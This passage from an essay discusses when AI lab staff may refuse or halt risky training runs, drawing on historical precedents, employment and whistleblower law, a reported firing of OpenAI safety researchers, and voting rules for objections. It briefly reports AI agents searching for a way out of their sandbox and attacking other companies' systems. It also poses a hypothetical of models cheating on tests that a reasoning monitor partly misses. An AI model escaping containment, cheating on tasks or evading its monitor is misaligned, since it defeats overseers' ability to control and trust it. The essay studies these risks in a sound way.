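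Even a careful limit depends on its assumptions. The Castle Bravo blast was much larger than the bomb's designers expected, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in its fuel, would add almost nothing to the explosion.

It is also unclear how safe the Manhattan Project's leaders needed the test to be. In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton apparently said that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later rejected this story and said there had never been any such chance. If Compton's figure was right, he was willing to accept around 7,000 expected deaths among the world's 2.3 billion people without being able to ask them.

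### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer genes between people. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he postponed the experiment.

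In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories included several inventors of gene splicing, who had the most to gain from using it. Other gene-splicing work continued, and as far as anyone knows, scientists around the world observed the moratorium.

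The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and worked out conditions for starting again. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and many experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded.

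In one later test of the danger, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria spread the infection very poorly. The NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s. No known disaster followed, but this doesn't show that the moratorium prevented one. The paused experiments may have been safe all along, and James Watson, who signed the letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake.

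Others thought the biologists' meeting was too narrow because it concentrated on accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The scientists also made most of the decisions themselves, without the agreement of the people living near their laboratories. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary halt on some of the work at Harvard.

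### The pledge against missile-defence money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. Two years later physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept SDI funding. They thought the shield couldn't work as promised and would speed up the arms race. They also thought university scientists who took the money would make the program look respectable. By mid-1986 about 6,500 academics and graduate students had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's top 20 physics departments.

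The computer scientist David Parnas refused for a reason closer to the one AI researchers give. He resigned from an SDI advisory panel on computing in 1985, giving up a fee of $1,000 a day. He accepted that the programme might produce some software, but argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that no one could ever have good grounds for trusting it. Its programmers would have to guess how the enemy would attack, they could never test it in realistic conditions, and it would have to work the first time.

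Defence contractors and government laboratories carried on with most of the research, and SDI's managers said they had plenty of proposals from universities. Many of the signatories had probably never wanted the money. The government never built the shield Reagan had described, and it reorganised the programme under another name in 1993. But by then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the American Physical Society had concluded in 1987 that researchers would need at least a decade to learn whether the laser and particle-beam weapons were feasible. The pledge may have encouraged doubts in Congress, but its influence is hard to separate from other causes.

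### When restraint held

Work stopped only in the DNA case, and three conditions seem to have helped.

| Case | Who could carry on | Test for going ahead | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | Thousands of others on the project | None that the project shared | A government that wanted the bomb |
| Trinity | The whole project, which never stopped | Energy losses must exceed gains | The same government |
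| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories with the technique | Containment matched to the estimated risk | Mostly public funders with no stake in speed |
| Missile defence | Contractors, government laboratories and other academics | None | A government that wanted the system |

The biologists' leaders could reach most of the people able to do the experiments. They asked for a short halt to a few kinds of work, and everyone knew a meeting would follow to settle the terms for resuming. The NIH could later withhold grants from anyone who ignored its rules. By contrast, SDI's critics asked for an indefinite refusal, and the funder was the organisation they opposed.

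Four famous cases can't show which condition mattered most. For instance, biologists waited for months before the NIH wrote its guidelines, when no rule forced them to, and public funding doesn't explain why. Reputation may have been enough at that stage. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have had to publish the result to get credit, and other biologists would then have known who broke it.

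### How well the comparison fits AI

Frontier AI resembles early gene splicing in some ways. By Amodei's count, only a handful of companies can train models near the frontier, fewer than the laboratories that could splice genes by 1975. In both fields, some of the people who know the technology best were the first to warn about it. In the AI pauses of 2026, the labs stopped the riskiest training but continued other research, much as the biologists had done.

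Large AI runs are funded very differently from the research discussed at Asilomar. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists at Asilomar worked for public institutions and could speak freely, and that this was no longer true of a field with so many people in private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their runs with revenue and investors' money, so no public funder can make them wait by withholding a grant. The nearest substitute may be control over advanced chips, but a government would have to choose to use it to delay runs.

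A lab can also break an agreement in secret much more easily. It doesn't have to publish anything to profit from a training run, and it can use the model internally for months. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but not which model is training inside it.

AI labs train models in sandboxes, which serve the same purpose as the biologists' secure laboratories, and repair the sandboxes before restarting training. But OpenAI's agents searched for a way out, which Asilomar's weakened bacteria couldn't do. A more capable model is likely to find more flaws in its sandbox, so an AI lab can't assume that one level of containment will remain adequate.

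The biologists also knew what to do with the time they gained. They could weaken a bacterium, feed it to mice and measure the danger on a small scale, and they could run these tests with the same virus DNA and kind of bacteria that they were worried about. AI researchers can run some similar experiments, as Anthropic did when it trained a model on flawed RL environments, but the results apply to a larger run only if the larger model learns in the same way.

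## What protects a lab employee who refuses?

Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An engineer at a California lab who refuses to prepare a run with unrepaired environments therefore needs a legal exception to protect her from dismissal. She might have one if she reported a danger, acted together with colleagues, or declined a kind of task that the law lets people decline. Legislators have done much more to protect people who report dangers than people who decline work.

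### Reporting a danger

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier labs whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To qualify, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The ways it lists for this to happen include a model evading its developer's control.

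Other laws are broader in some ways and narrower in others.

| Law | What an employee can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Breaches of federal law, some security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people inside the company |
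| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the EU's AI Act from August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | The company or a public authority, and the public in narrower circumstances |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and some other wrongs | The employer or a designated regulator, and others under stricter conditions |

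The British law doesn't require the danger to be illegal, so a report about a lawful but dangerous training run could qualify. An EU report has to concern a breach of the law. In the United States, some members of Congress have been relying on persuasion, and in a letter of 29 October twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

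None of this does much to protect an employee who refuses. Suppose the engineer reports the broken environments on Monday, refuses to work on the run on Tuesday and loses her job on Friday. If SB 53 covers her, she has to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The lab then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and it can cite her refusal as the reason. She would be in a stronger legal position if she had reported the problem and kept working.

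### The doctor who would not test a drug

The American case closest to a refused training run is *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1980. Grace Pierce directed research at Ortho, a drug company. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing a liquid form of loperamide, a diarrhoea treatment, for infants, children and the elderly. The formula contained a lot of saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer.

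The team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But the marketing division wanted to go ahead, and everyone except Pierce agreed to. She thought it was wrong to give the drug to children and old people while saccharin's safety was in dispute, and she refused to continue. Ortho took her off the project. She regarded this as a demotion, resigned, and sued, claiming the company had forced her out.

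The court gave at-will employees like her a new right to sue if their dismissal violates "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate usually comes from legislation, regulations or earlier court decisions, but the court accepted that a professional code of ethics may sometimes contain one. It also recognised that professionals may have a duty to decline work that their code forbids.

Pierce still lost, without a trial, though one judge dissented. She relied on the Hippocratic oath, in which doctors promise not to do harm, but the court found nothing in the oath that specifically prohibited her research. It treated her objection as a matter of personal morals, which don't give an employee a right to keep her job. Ortho couldn't test the drug on people until it had filed an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the court reasoned that Pierce could not have harmed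 anyone by continuing to work. It added that the case would have been very different if the FDA had turned down the application and Ortho had insisted on human tests anyway.

An AI researcher would face some of the same problems. The ACM code is more specific than the Hippocratic oath about systems whose risks nobody can predict, but it deals with deploying them, not training them. A court also might not accept a voluntary society's code as public policy. It would probably treat the objection that nobody understands the model like Pierce's worry about saccharin, as a point on which informed people disagree.

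The court's argument about harm is much weaker for AI, though. Ortho could continue its research without exposing a patient, whereas unreleased AI agents have attacked other companies' systems. No American regulator has to approve a frontier model before a lab gives it tools. The court also feared "chaos" if one doctor could decide whether research continued, but Ortho could still give the work to someone else after Pierce refused.

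### Where the law does allow refusal

Some states have since protected refusal by statute. New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 covers employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal, or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or the environment. An employee who objects to a legal training run would still have to identify such a mandate.

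In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in a violation of the law. A state appeals court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that the activity must actually break the law, so an employee's sincere belief that it does isn't enough.

SB 53 might help a researcher meet that standard. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a lab's framework promises a particular safeguard before training continues, and the lab goes ahead without it, the run arguably breaks state law and an employee can refuse to help. But this works only for firm promises, and Anthropic's safety goals are not firm. A federal law could also remove this argument. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticises a draft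 federal bill from Anthropic that would stop states from requiring labs to publish safety plans. Anthropic says it will rewrite the part that overrides state law.

New York comes closest to giving employees a right to refuse lawful training work. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected employees who refuse to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. Legislators did not write the law with AI training in mind, and a court might find that a general fear of opaque models does not amount to a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. An engineer could make a better case if reviewers had flagged the training environments and an earlier copy of the model had escaped its sandbox. New York law would also have to cover her, and it does not cover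 the many researchers who work in California.

US federal law gives workers only a narrow right to refuse dangerous work. In 1974 a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen suspended above the floor. Less than two weeks later, two colleagues refused to go out on the screen, and Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld the federal regulation that protected them.

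That regulation protects a worker who refuses only if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative, and have too little time to get help from the safety authorities. Where possible, they must also have asked the employer to fix the problem. The danger must be to the person refusing, so the rule doesn't cover an engineer who refuses a run only because the model might harm other people.

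British law offers more protection on this point. Under section 100 of the Employment Rights Act, it is automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger he reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal ruled that "other persons" can include the public. A researcher who won't help train a dangerous model is in quite a similar position, but the harm from a model may be less immediate than the harm from bad chicken, so the researcher would need evidence that the danger was imminent.

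American employers must also accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this causes undue hardship, and federal guidelines extend this to moral beliefs held with the strength of religious ones. An employee who thinks it is always wrong to create a mind might qualify, but one who thinks a run should wait three months because of its test results probably would not.

### Refusing together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects American employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1959 seven machinists walked out of a bitterly cold workshop in Baltimore, and the Supreme Court later ruled that their employer had fired them illegally.

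The protest has to concern the workers' interests as employees. HR News points to *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that even political advocacy can be protected if it relates to those interests. A protest about a cold workshop obviously meets that test, but one about a training run that endangers the public may not. Colleagues who demand a right to decline certain assignments would have a better argument, because they would be asking to change their own duties. Supervisors and managers are not protected, and they may include the research leads a lab would find hardest to replace.

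Protection also depends on the form of the refusal. Employees who strike stop all their work and give up their pay. If they keep working but refuse some tasks, courts generally treat this as an unprotected partial strike. A team that walks out over a run may therefore have more protection than one that refuses the run but continues its other work, even though many people would consider the second choice more moderate. Employers may still permanently replace protected strikers who are striking for better terms.

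Such questions can take years to settle. In 2024, Google fired about 28 employees, or about 50 by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted offices and made colleagues feel unsafe. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that April, and HR News found no publicly reported outcome more than two years later.

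A union contract would help an individual objector much more. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to take out a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty, and his union's contract let drivers refuse unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court held that someone who honestly and reasonably invokes such a right engages in concerted activity, even when acting alone. If a lab's staff negotiated a right to refuse certain runs, an engineer who used it might therefore have federal protection as well as a claim under the contract.

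### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are asking for an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They also want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries, restore an abandoned commitment on weapons and surveillance, and set up an independent ethics body.

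The campaign is mainly about who uses the technology, not whether anyone can interpret it. A right to refuse work "on moral grounds" could still cover a training run if the final wording is that broad. But *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers particularly want to be able to withdraw from work on automated killing and surveillance, so they might settle for a narrower clause.

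In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition. The vote covered only existing union members, and Google said there had been no vote to unionise, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian report, says the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service.

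The talks did not satisfy the staff. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (WIRED, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The unions would represent about 1,000 to 1,200 people. By 1 December the employees expected a vote soon.

Even if the unions win recognition, they may not get the right to refuse. Steinhorn reports that management says staff can negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Management seems to be largely right about what the law can compel, since Britain's compulsory recognition procedure gives a union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss more, but the union would have to persuade or pressure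 it.

A DeepMind developer told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that staff would discuss a "research strike", stopping work on improvements to Gemini, Google's main AI model, if the company ignored their concerns. British law protects a strike only if it is mainly about matters such as terms of employment. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to block transmission of a football final to South Africa in protest at apartheid, and the Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that the ruling might have been different if the staff had first asked for a contract clause excusing them from such broadcasts. Lord Cross later warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into an employment one just by demanding a clause. The DeepMind staff's demand for a personal right to refuse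 may therefore matter legally as well as morally, if they really want to use it.

### Promises, contracts and shares

Labs also make their own promises. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy bans retaliation against people who report problems in good faith, and the company has an anonymous hotline. In its 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which ban criticism of the company, to stop people from raising safety concerns. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These commitments cover raising concerns but don't say that an employee may turn down an assignment.

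Labs adopted some of these protections after embarrassing disclosures. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken any back, dropped the terms, and released most former employees from them. Anthropic admitted that summer that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

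In October 2026, Google DeepMind also came under criticism for its employment contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over military work, told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also left, published the clause. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google removed the lifetime restriction for new hires. Existing contracts were unchanged at that point, but Steinhorn later reported that the company was considering amending those too.

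British law already voids a gag clause if it would stop a protected disclosure. But a researcher who isn't sure whether her criticism qualifies may stay silent anyway, and one DeepMind employee thought an unenforceable clause was meant to intimidate. A gag clause also weakens refusal as a form of protest, because someone who loses her job for refusing to work on a run may be afraid to tell the public why.

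Unvested shares probably deter most researchers from refusing more than any contract clause does. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $2.4 million that vest evenly over 48 months. If the lab dismisses her after 15 months, she keeps the shares that have vested but loses the remaining 33 months' worth, or $1.65 million. Coxon chose when to give up his unvested shares, but someone who refuses and stays lets the company choose the date. The engineer might recover part of the loss in court, but only after paying lawyers and waiting, possibly for years.

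### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 (the date is from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). All three co-wrote the 2025 position paper on monitoring chains of thought. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to adopt designs that move more of a model's reasoning out of readable text. Wang had signed the petition for pacing AI development.

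The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included Pachocki. Balesni and others then wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

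METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the attack, so Korbak was also in contact with him, partly through the messaging app Signal. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

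They say they were given different reasons. Korbak was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, although, as he put it, "talking to METR was my job". Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which makes Wang's dismissal harder to understand. By their account, none of the three received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

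On 8 October they published a letter asking OpenAI's board members and safety committees to have the company keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and support open discussion between its researchers and the rest of the field. According to thezvi, they also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising concerns about monitorability. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

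OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In its full statement, published by The Indian Express (2026), the company said it had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also agreed with the letter about monitorability. *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, in The Hans India, reports that the company later cited a "pattern of misconduct", again without details.

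Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who spoke to The Information, or whether the researchers' advocacy influenced the decision. The different explanations and the simultaneous meetings make it reasonable to suspect a pretext. But a company that had found a real breach might also stay vague, to protect its secrets and avoid a lawsuit. Understanding AI observes that OpenAI would have strong reasons not to admit any retaliation, so its denial is weak evidence too. The House Democrats asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence.

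SB 53 could protect what the three told managers about a catastrophic risk, but not a conversation with METR or Greenblatt, because outside evaluators are not on its list of recipients. This is a problem for anyone worried about unreadable models, because model designs are among labs' most closely guarded secrets. Even Anthropic, which is giving METR's staff access similar to its own employees', told its employees not to share model architectures with METR.

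The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to retreat from outside scrutiny. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI instead signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, but argues that the access still falls short of what Altman had pledged. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's warning to an evaluator may therefore never become public.

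None of the three had refused to work on a run, so their case is poor evidence of how a lab would treat someone who did. But it shows that well-known safety researchers can lose their jobs at short notice while doing work their employer says it values. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. If so, some may also be less willing to refuse an assignment, particularly because refusing would give the lab a reason to fire them that it could state openly.

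## What would a workable norm of refusal look like?

The law offers little protection to an employee who refuses to work on a training run, so most of it would have to come from rules that labs and their staff agree on. A hypothetical case makes the difficulties easier to see.

Suppose a lab asks a team of 20 to start a large RL run on a new model design, which reuses its layers many more times than the current one before it writes each word. When models built on the current design cheat on test tasks, a monitor that reads their reasoning catches 90% of the attempts, but it catches only 70% of attempts by a small trial version of the new design. One engineer doesn't want to work on the run, and several colleagues share her doubts.

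### Stepping aside or stopping the run

The engineer may only want to stay out of the run, or she may want nobody to start it. She shouldn't have to convince anyone that the run is dangerous before she steps aside, because if she is wrong, the lab loses only some of one person's time. If she stops the run by mistake, she has overruled 19 colleagues and delayed everyone, so a power to stop it needs evidence, someone to judge it and a time limit.

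The difference between stepping aside and vetoing a run shrinks when a researcher is hard to replace. If she is the only person who can get the new design to train properly, she in practice vetoes the run by stepping aside. The lab can avoid this by making sure at least two people understand each essential part of the run.

A government could also have the power to stop training, but it could probably use it only very late. Wiblin describes the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated, under which the Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally and take it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and prove both again every 45 days. A monitor that misses 30% of cheating is a bad sign, but no judge would call it an imminent catastrophe. The engineer's colleagues would ask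 for a stop long before a court could order one.

### How much evidence is enough?

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, proposed eight rules for decisions like this in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). One is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He also ranks the kinds of evidence a lab might offer.

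Saunders ranks a mathematical proof of safety highest, followed by a theory good enough to calculate the risk, but he doesn't expect either for AI. Below these he puts a safety case that scientists broadly accept, backed by tests, and then extensive testing that tries to bring out dangerous abilities and fails. Next is the case where a system did something dangerous, but its developers understand why and have fixed the cause. If they have only patched the specific behaviour, he considers the risk unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, because nobody knows how many similar problems remain. At the bottom are arguments that no outsider has examined and, last, "vibes".

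Saunders at first suggested that the benefits might need to be ten times the harms. After readers objected that this would cripple even responsible developers, he said he would prefer something like a 95% chance that the decision does more good than harm, allowing for the decision-makers' bias.

In the invented case, his ranking rules out the easy answer of retraining the monitor on the cheating it missed until it catches 90% again, because that would be a patch. It would be more convincing if testers wrote new tasks that neither the model nor the monitor had seen, and the monitor still caught 90% of the cheating.

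The number of attempts also matters. With 50 attempts, a monitor that really catches 80% will score 90% or better about one time in 20. With 200 attempts, this happens well under one time in 1,000. The lab should fix the number in advance. Otherwise, it could keep repeating a small test until the monitor passes.

Even a good result would justify only starting the run, because the full model may be much harder to read than the trial version. The team could ask the lab to repeat the test on saved copies during training and to stop if the monitor's score falls below, say, 80%. This would require far less than an explanation of how the model works. But it would not cover harmful behaviour that needs no written reasoning, so the engineer might reasonably ask for tests of the model's actions as well.

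### Who should judge the evidence?

Saunders wants decisions like this to rest on the broadest legitimate authority that is practical, including, at a minimum, people with no conflict of interest. He doubts that even people who have worked hard to make a system safe can think critically about its dangers, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the lab's own safety team. One reader replied that a very broad audience would judge by the lowest common denominator, and preferred a small trusted group whose work others could inspect.

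Outside evaluators with access to a lab are the nearest thing to such a group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

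The engineer is worried about the model's architecture, which METR's access doesn't cover. Evaluators could still measure how readable the trial version is. But without seeing the design, they would struggle to judge how much less readable a larger version might be, or whether the lab had a more readable alternative.

Reuters also reports a concern that labs choose their own reviewers. A lab that dislikes one evaluator's answers could hire another for the next run. METR has proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, which would at least let the engineer explain her doubts without her manager in the room. Access to a lab doesn't give evaluators the power to stop its training, so the lab would have to promise in advance to wait for their answer.

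### Raising an objection and settling it

Staff who already have evidence against a run should object before it starts. The lab can then reassign people easily, and nobody gains bargaining power by waiting until the last day. This is fair only if the lab shows the team the trial results early, perhaps giving them two weeks to object from the day they receive the results. After the run starts, people could object only to something new, such as a lower score on a saved copy of the model. Otherwise one engineer could reopen the same argument every week.

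The lab should offer the engineer other work of similar standing, and her shares should keep vesting. She could work on a model with more readable reasoning. Improving the monitor for the new design is the more obvious job, but it might make the run happen sooner. An objecting doctor often has to refer the patient to someone else, but the engineer shouldn't have to find her own replacement. She should still tell her colleagues anything they need to run the training safely, such as how to shut it down.

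She should also write down her reasons, including the results she saw, what she expects to go wrong and what would change her mind. Her manager should add a reply. If she predicts that the monitor will catch less than 75% of cheating in the full model, the lab can later check whether she was right. After several runs, everyone would have a better idea whose warnings to take seriously.

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, warns that when someone complains internally and a leak follows, the company can easily guess that the same person was responsible. That risk might discourage the engineer from putting an objection on record, especially if she thinks she may need to go to a regulator later. Giving the outside evaluators a copy would stop the lab from quietly losing the record, but it wouldn't protect her from suspicion.

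If the objection stops the run, the lab and the objectors should agree on what would let it resume. Here the condition might be that the monitor catches 90% of 200 new attempts and that the evaluators confirm the result. Saunders similarly asks companies that say they have to race to write down when they would stop, for instance if their lead became large enough that they no longer needed to hurry. Meanwhile, he suggests, they could make existing models more reliable instead of more capable, which a paused team could also work on.

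Someone also has to decide what happens if the review is late. If the stop lapses automatically, the lab can wait it out by handing over data slowly, but if it lasts until the evaluators are satisfied, they can block the run indefinitely. One compromise is for the stop to lapse after 30 days unless the lab has withheld something the evaluators asked for.

### How many people should it take to stop a run?

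Suppose anyone on the team can stop the run alone, and the run is in fact safe. If each of the 20 people has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of them stops it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Nobody on the team has to be selfish or especially nervous for this to happen. It is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described for groups whose members can each act alone and all want what is best for everyone. In their model, an action has a true value V, and each person sees V plus a random error. Each acts if the value looks positive to them. When V is negative, the chance that at least one of N people wrongly goes ahead is

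P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the chance that any one of them makes the mistake. If V is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%, and with four people P is already about 50%. The most optimistic person decides for the whole group. When each person can block an action instead, the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, and the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues' examples include the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members.

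Requiring several people to object reduces false alarms, but it also misses more real dangers. Suppose each person has an independent 15% chance of recognizing a dangerous run.

| Objections needed to stop the run | Chance of stopping a safe run | Chance of missing a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 4% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 40% |

The best trigger depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous run than to stop a safe one. If 1% of runs are dangerous, a single objection is the best of the three triggers when missing a dangerous run is more than about 270 times as bad. One objection might be enough to trigger a three-day review, because delaying a safe run that briefly does little harm. A three-month stop would do much more harm, so it should require several objections or the evaluators' agreement.

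Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts. They can also allow for the unilateralist's curse in their own judgement. For the engineer, this means asking why 19 colleagues saw the same results and said nothing. She should be less confident if they didn't notice a problem, but she can infer very little from their silence if they noticed one and were afraid to speak.

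The group can also vote. Bostrom and colleagues find that in their model a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the true value, but they assume that people are as likely to overestimate that value as to underestimate it. In the invented case only 15% of the team would notice a real danger, so a majority would almost never vote to stop.

All these figures assume that people make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one safe run in ten produces a misleading test result, which gives each team member a 50% chance of raising a false alarm, and that nobody raises one otherwise. Each person's overall rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%. The chance of three or more is about the same, because people nearly always object together, so requiring three objections no longer helps. Similarly, if everyone relies on one monitor that misses a certain kind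 of cheating, 20 people's silence is hardly better evidence than one person's. The lab could reduce this problem by collecting written judgements before the team meets and by giving some people different tests.

Who gets a vote matters too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think an activity is a bad idea may never learn to do it, so a vote among those who can do it leans towards going ahead. AI researchers who quit a lab over safety, or refused to join one, don't get a vote on its next run.

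*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record favours people who acted alone, and cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues, who discuss Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with the same clearance. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. They also accept that asking for more conformity makes things worse in a group that already discourages dissent, which could easily describe a lab where colleagues are afraid to raise concerns.

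The curse also applies between companies, where it makes training more likely. If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous run to be safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will start it. A norm that restrained lone objectors inside labs but let any lab start a run alone would not address this larger problem.

### Pledges that depend on other people

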